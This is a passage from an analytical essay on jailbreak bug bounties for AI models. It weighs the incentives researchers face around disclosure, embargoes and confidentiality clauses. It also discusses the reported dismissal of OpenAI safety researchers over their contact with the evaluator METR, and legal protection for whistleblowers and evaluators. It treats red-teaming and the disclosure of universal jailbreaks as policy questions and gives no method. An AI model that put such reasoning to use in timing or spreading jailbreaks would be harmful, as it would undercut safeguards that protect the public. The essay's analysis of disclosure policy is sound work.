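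A long embargo reduces s even if the researcher is sure to publish eventually, because someone else may publish first. For example, if a paper that appears three months late keeps 75% of its value, and there is a 20% chance that another group will publish in the meantime, s is 0.6. Developers could limit this loss by recording the date of each report and later confirming who reported first. The researcher could also publish a cryptographic hash of her report, as Anthropic has done for unpatched software flaws.

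Money and credit appeal to different people. An academic may need a publication more than $20,000, while a professional tester may prefer the money. Someone who posts jailbreaks under a pseudonym may mostly want attention on the day of a launch, which they would lose under an embargo. A developer that offers only money and requires permanent confidentiality will tend to attract the professionals and lose many of the academics, who are the most likely to explain why a class of jailbreaks works.

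Reporting also takes more effort when a flaw affects several companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to report such a flaw to each company separately. If there are five companies and each report takes 2,000 of effort, c is 10,000, which offsets most of the 12,000 in delayed credit. The central reporting service that researchers have proposed would reduce this effort.

### Do bounties buy silence?

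A permanent confidentiality clause lets a company pay to keep an embarrassing flaw secret. If a researcher also faces a penalty of 25,000 for publishing and can't get credit, any bounty above 2,000 is enough to make her report the flaw privately. By threatening outsiders, a company could therefore buy permanent silence for just over 2,000, instead of the 22,000 it would cost without the threat. The researcher would be acting sensibly, but the public would never learn about the flaw.

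Anthropic's terms are also one-sided. The company can publish anything participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them, but participants need its consent to describe their own work.

The best defence of these terms is that they concern biology. A blocked jailbreak may work again in another form or on another company's model, and publishing the test questions would show people which dangerous information to look for. These risks justify keeping the method secret for a long time, perhaps permanently, but not hiding the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and the company fixed it in April. A bounty could let participants disclose such facts after a fixed period while still forbidding them to publish the method. Anthropic has already published totals for several bounties, so it evidently considers some disclosure safe.

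The same defence is much weaker for cyber jailbreaks of models that run on the developer's servers. Once the developer has blocked a jailbreak and warned other affected companies, the remaining danger may be small enough for the finder to publish an explanation. A confidentiality clause copied from a biological bounty would deny the finder academic credit while adding little safety.

### Do bounties create more jailbreakers?

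Payment also leads more people to search for bypasses, which is a downside in the earlier toy model of disclosure. Some will learn skills they can use elsewhere, and some will decide that publishing a jailbreak is worth more than the bounty.

But a bounty also makes each finder less likely to publish before a fix, which can outweigh the increase in the number of researchers. In the earlier model, a hundred researchers who each had a 10% chance of finding a flaw and then a 5% chance of publishing it early produced a 39.4% chance of early disclosure if no repair came. If a bounty doubles the number of researchers but cuts the 5% to 1%, the chance of early disclosure falls to 18.1%. Doubling the group lowers that chance as long as each finder becomes less than roughly half as likely to publish.

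A badly run bounty may not achieve that reduction. If only the first finder gets paid, everyone else who finds the same flaw has a working jailbreak and no reward. Someone whose report the company wrongly rejects also has a grievance. Confidentiality agreements bind the participants who signed them, but not rejected applicants, who may keep searching after reading about a $50,000 prize. Smaller payments for independent duplicates and quick explanations for rejected reports would help. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) gives people outside its bounty a form for submitting universal biological jailbreaks, so rejected applicants at least have somewhere to send them.

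### The OpenAI dismissals

Company employees face the same choice but risk more. An employee who reveals a concealed flaw could lose her salary, unvested shares and career in the industry. She may also be the only person who can tell an outside evaluator where to look.

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni's work had included dealing with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The researchers said in their letter that he had taken care to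 remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to revoke that access afterwards.

OpenAI said it dismissed all three for mishandling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

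OpenAI has kept its evidence private, and the dismissed researchers' account is also incomplete because they say they don't know the full allegations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi acknowledges that the company may have legal and ethical reasons for not publishing more. He also notes that Korbak had publicly said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not dismiss people for open criticism alone. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier OpenAI researcher, also says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. The three researchers' dismissals may have different explanations, since Wang's involved an inbox and Korbak's involved METR.

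In the model, doubt about what is allowed works like a penalty. Suppose an employee believes that a permitted conversation with METR carries a 5% chance of dismissal, and that losing her job would cost her $500,000. Her expected penalty is $25,000, the same as in the example where staying silent is the best option, and she gets neither a bounty nor public credit for talking. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed. If clear rules reduced the perceived chance of dismissal to 0.1%, the expected penalty would fall to $500.

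### Protection for staff and evaluators

California's frontier AI law prohibits developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

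The law doesn't list private evaluators among the protected recipients, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR can't rely on it in the same way. It also doesn't protect people who work for an outside evaluator. If METR or Apollo Research discovered a danger that a developer refused to disclose, its staff would have to rely on their contract with the developer or on other laws.

Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that 20 House Democrats had written to Sam Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's pause on new models until independent oversight existed. The letter can't compel OpenAI to do either. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had already said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*,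 but he was responding to the first report of the dismissals, before much evidence was public.

Developers can close part of this gap through their contracts. An evaluator's agreement could let the evaluator report serious dangers to a named government body despite the confidentiality clause, and bar the developer from ending the evaluation for doing so. The developer could promise employees the same protection when they answer an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope. It could also give a written reason for any dismissal connected with those conversations and let someone outside the company review it in confidence. The developer could still dismiss people who carelessly shared trade secrets, but would find it harder to use secrecy as a pretext.
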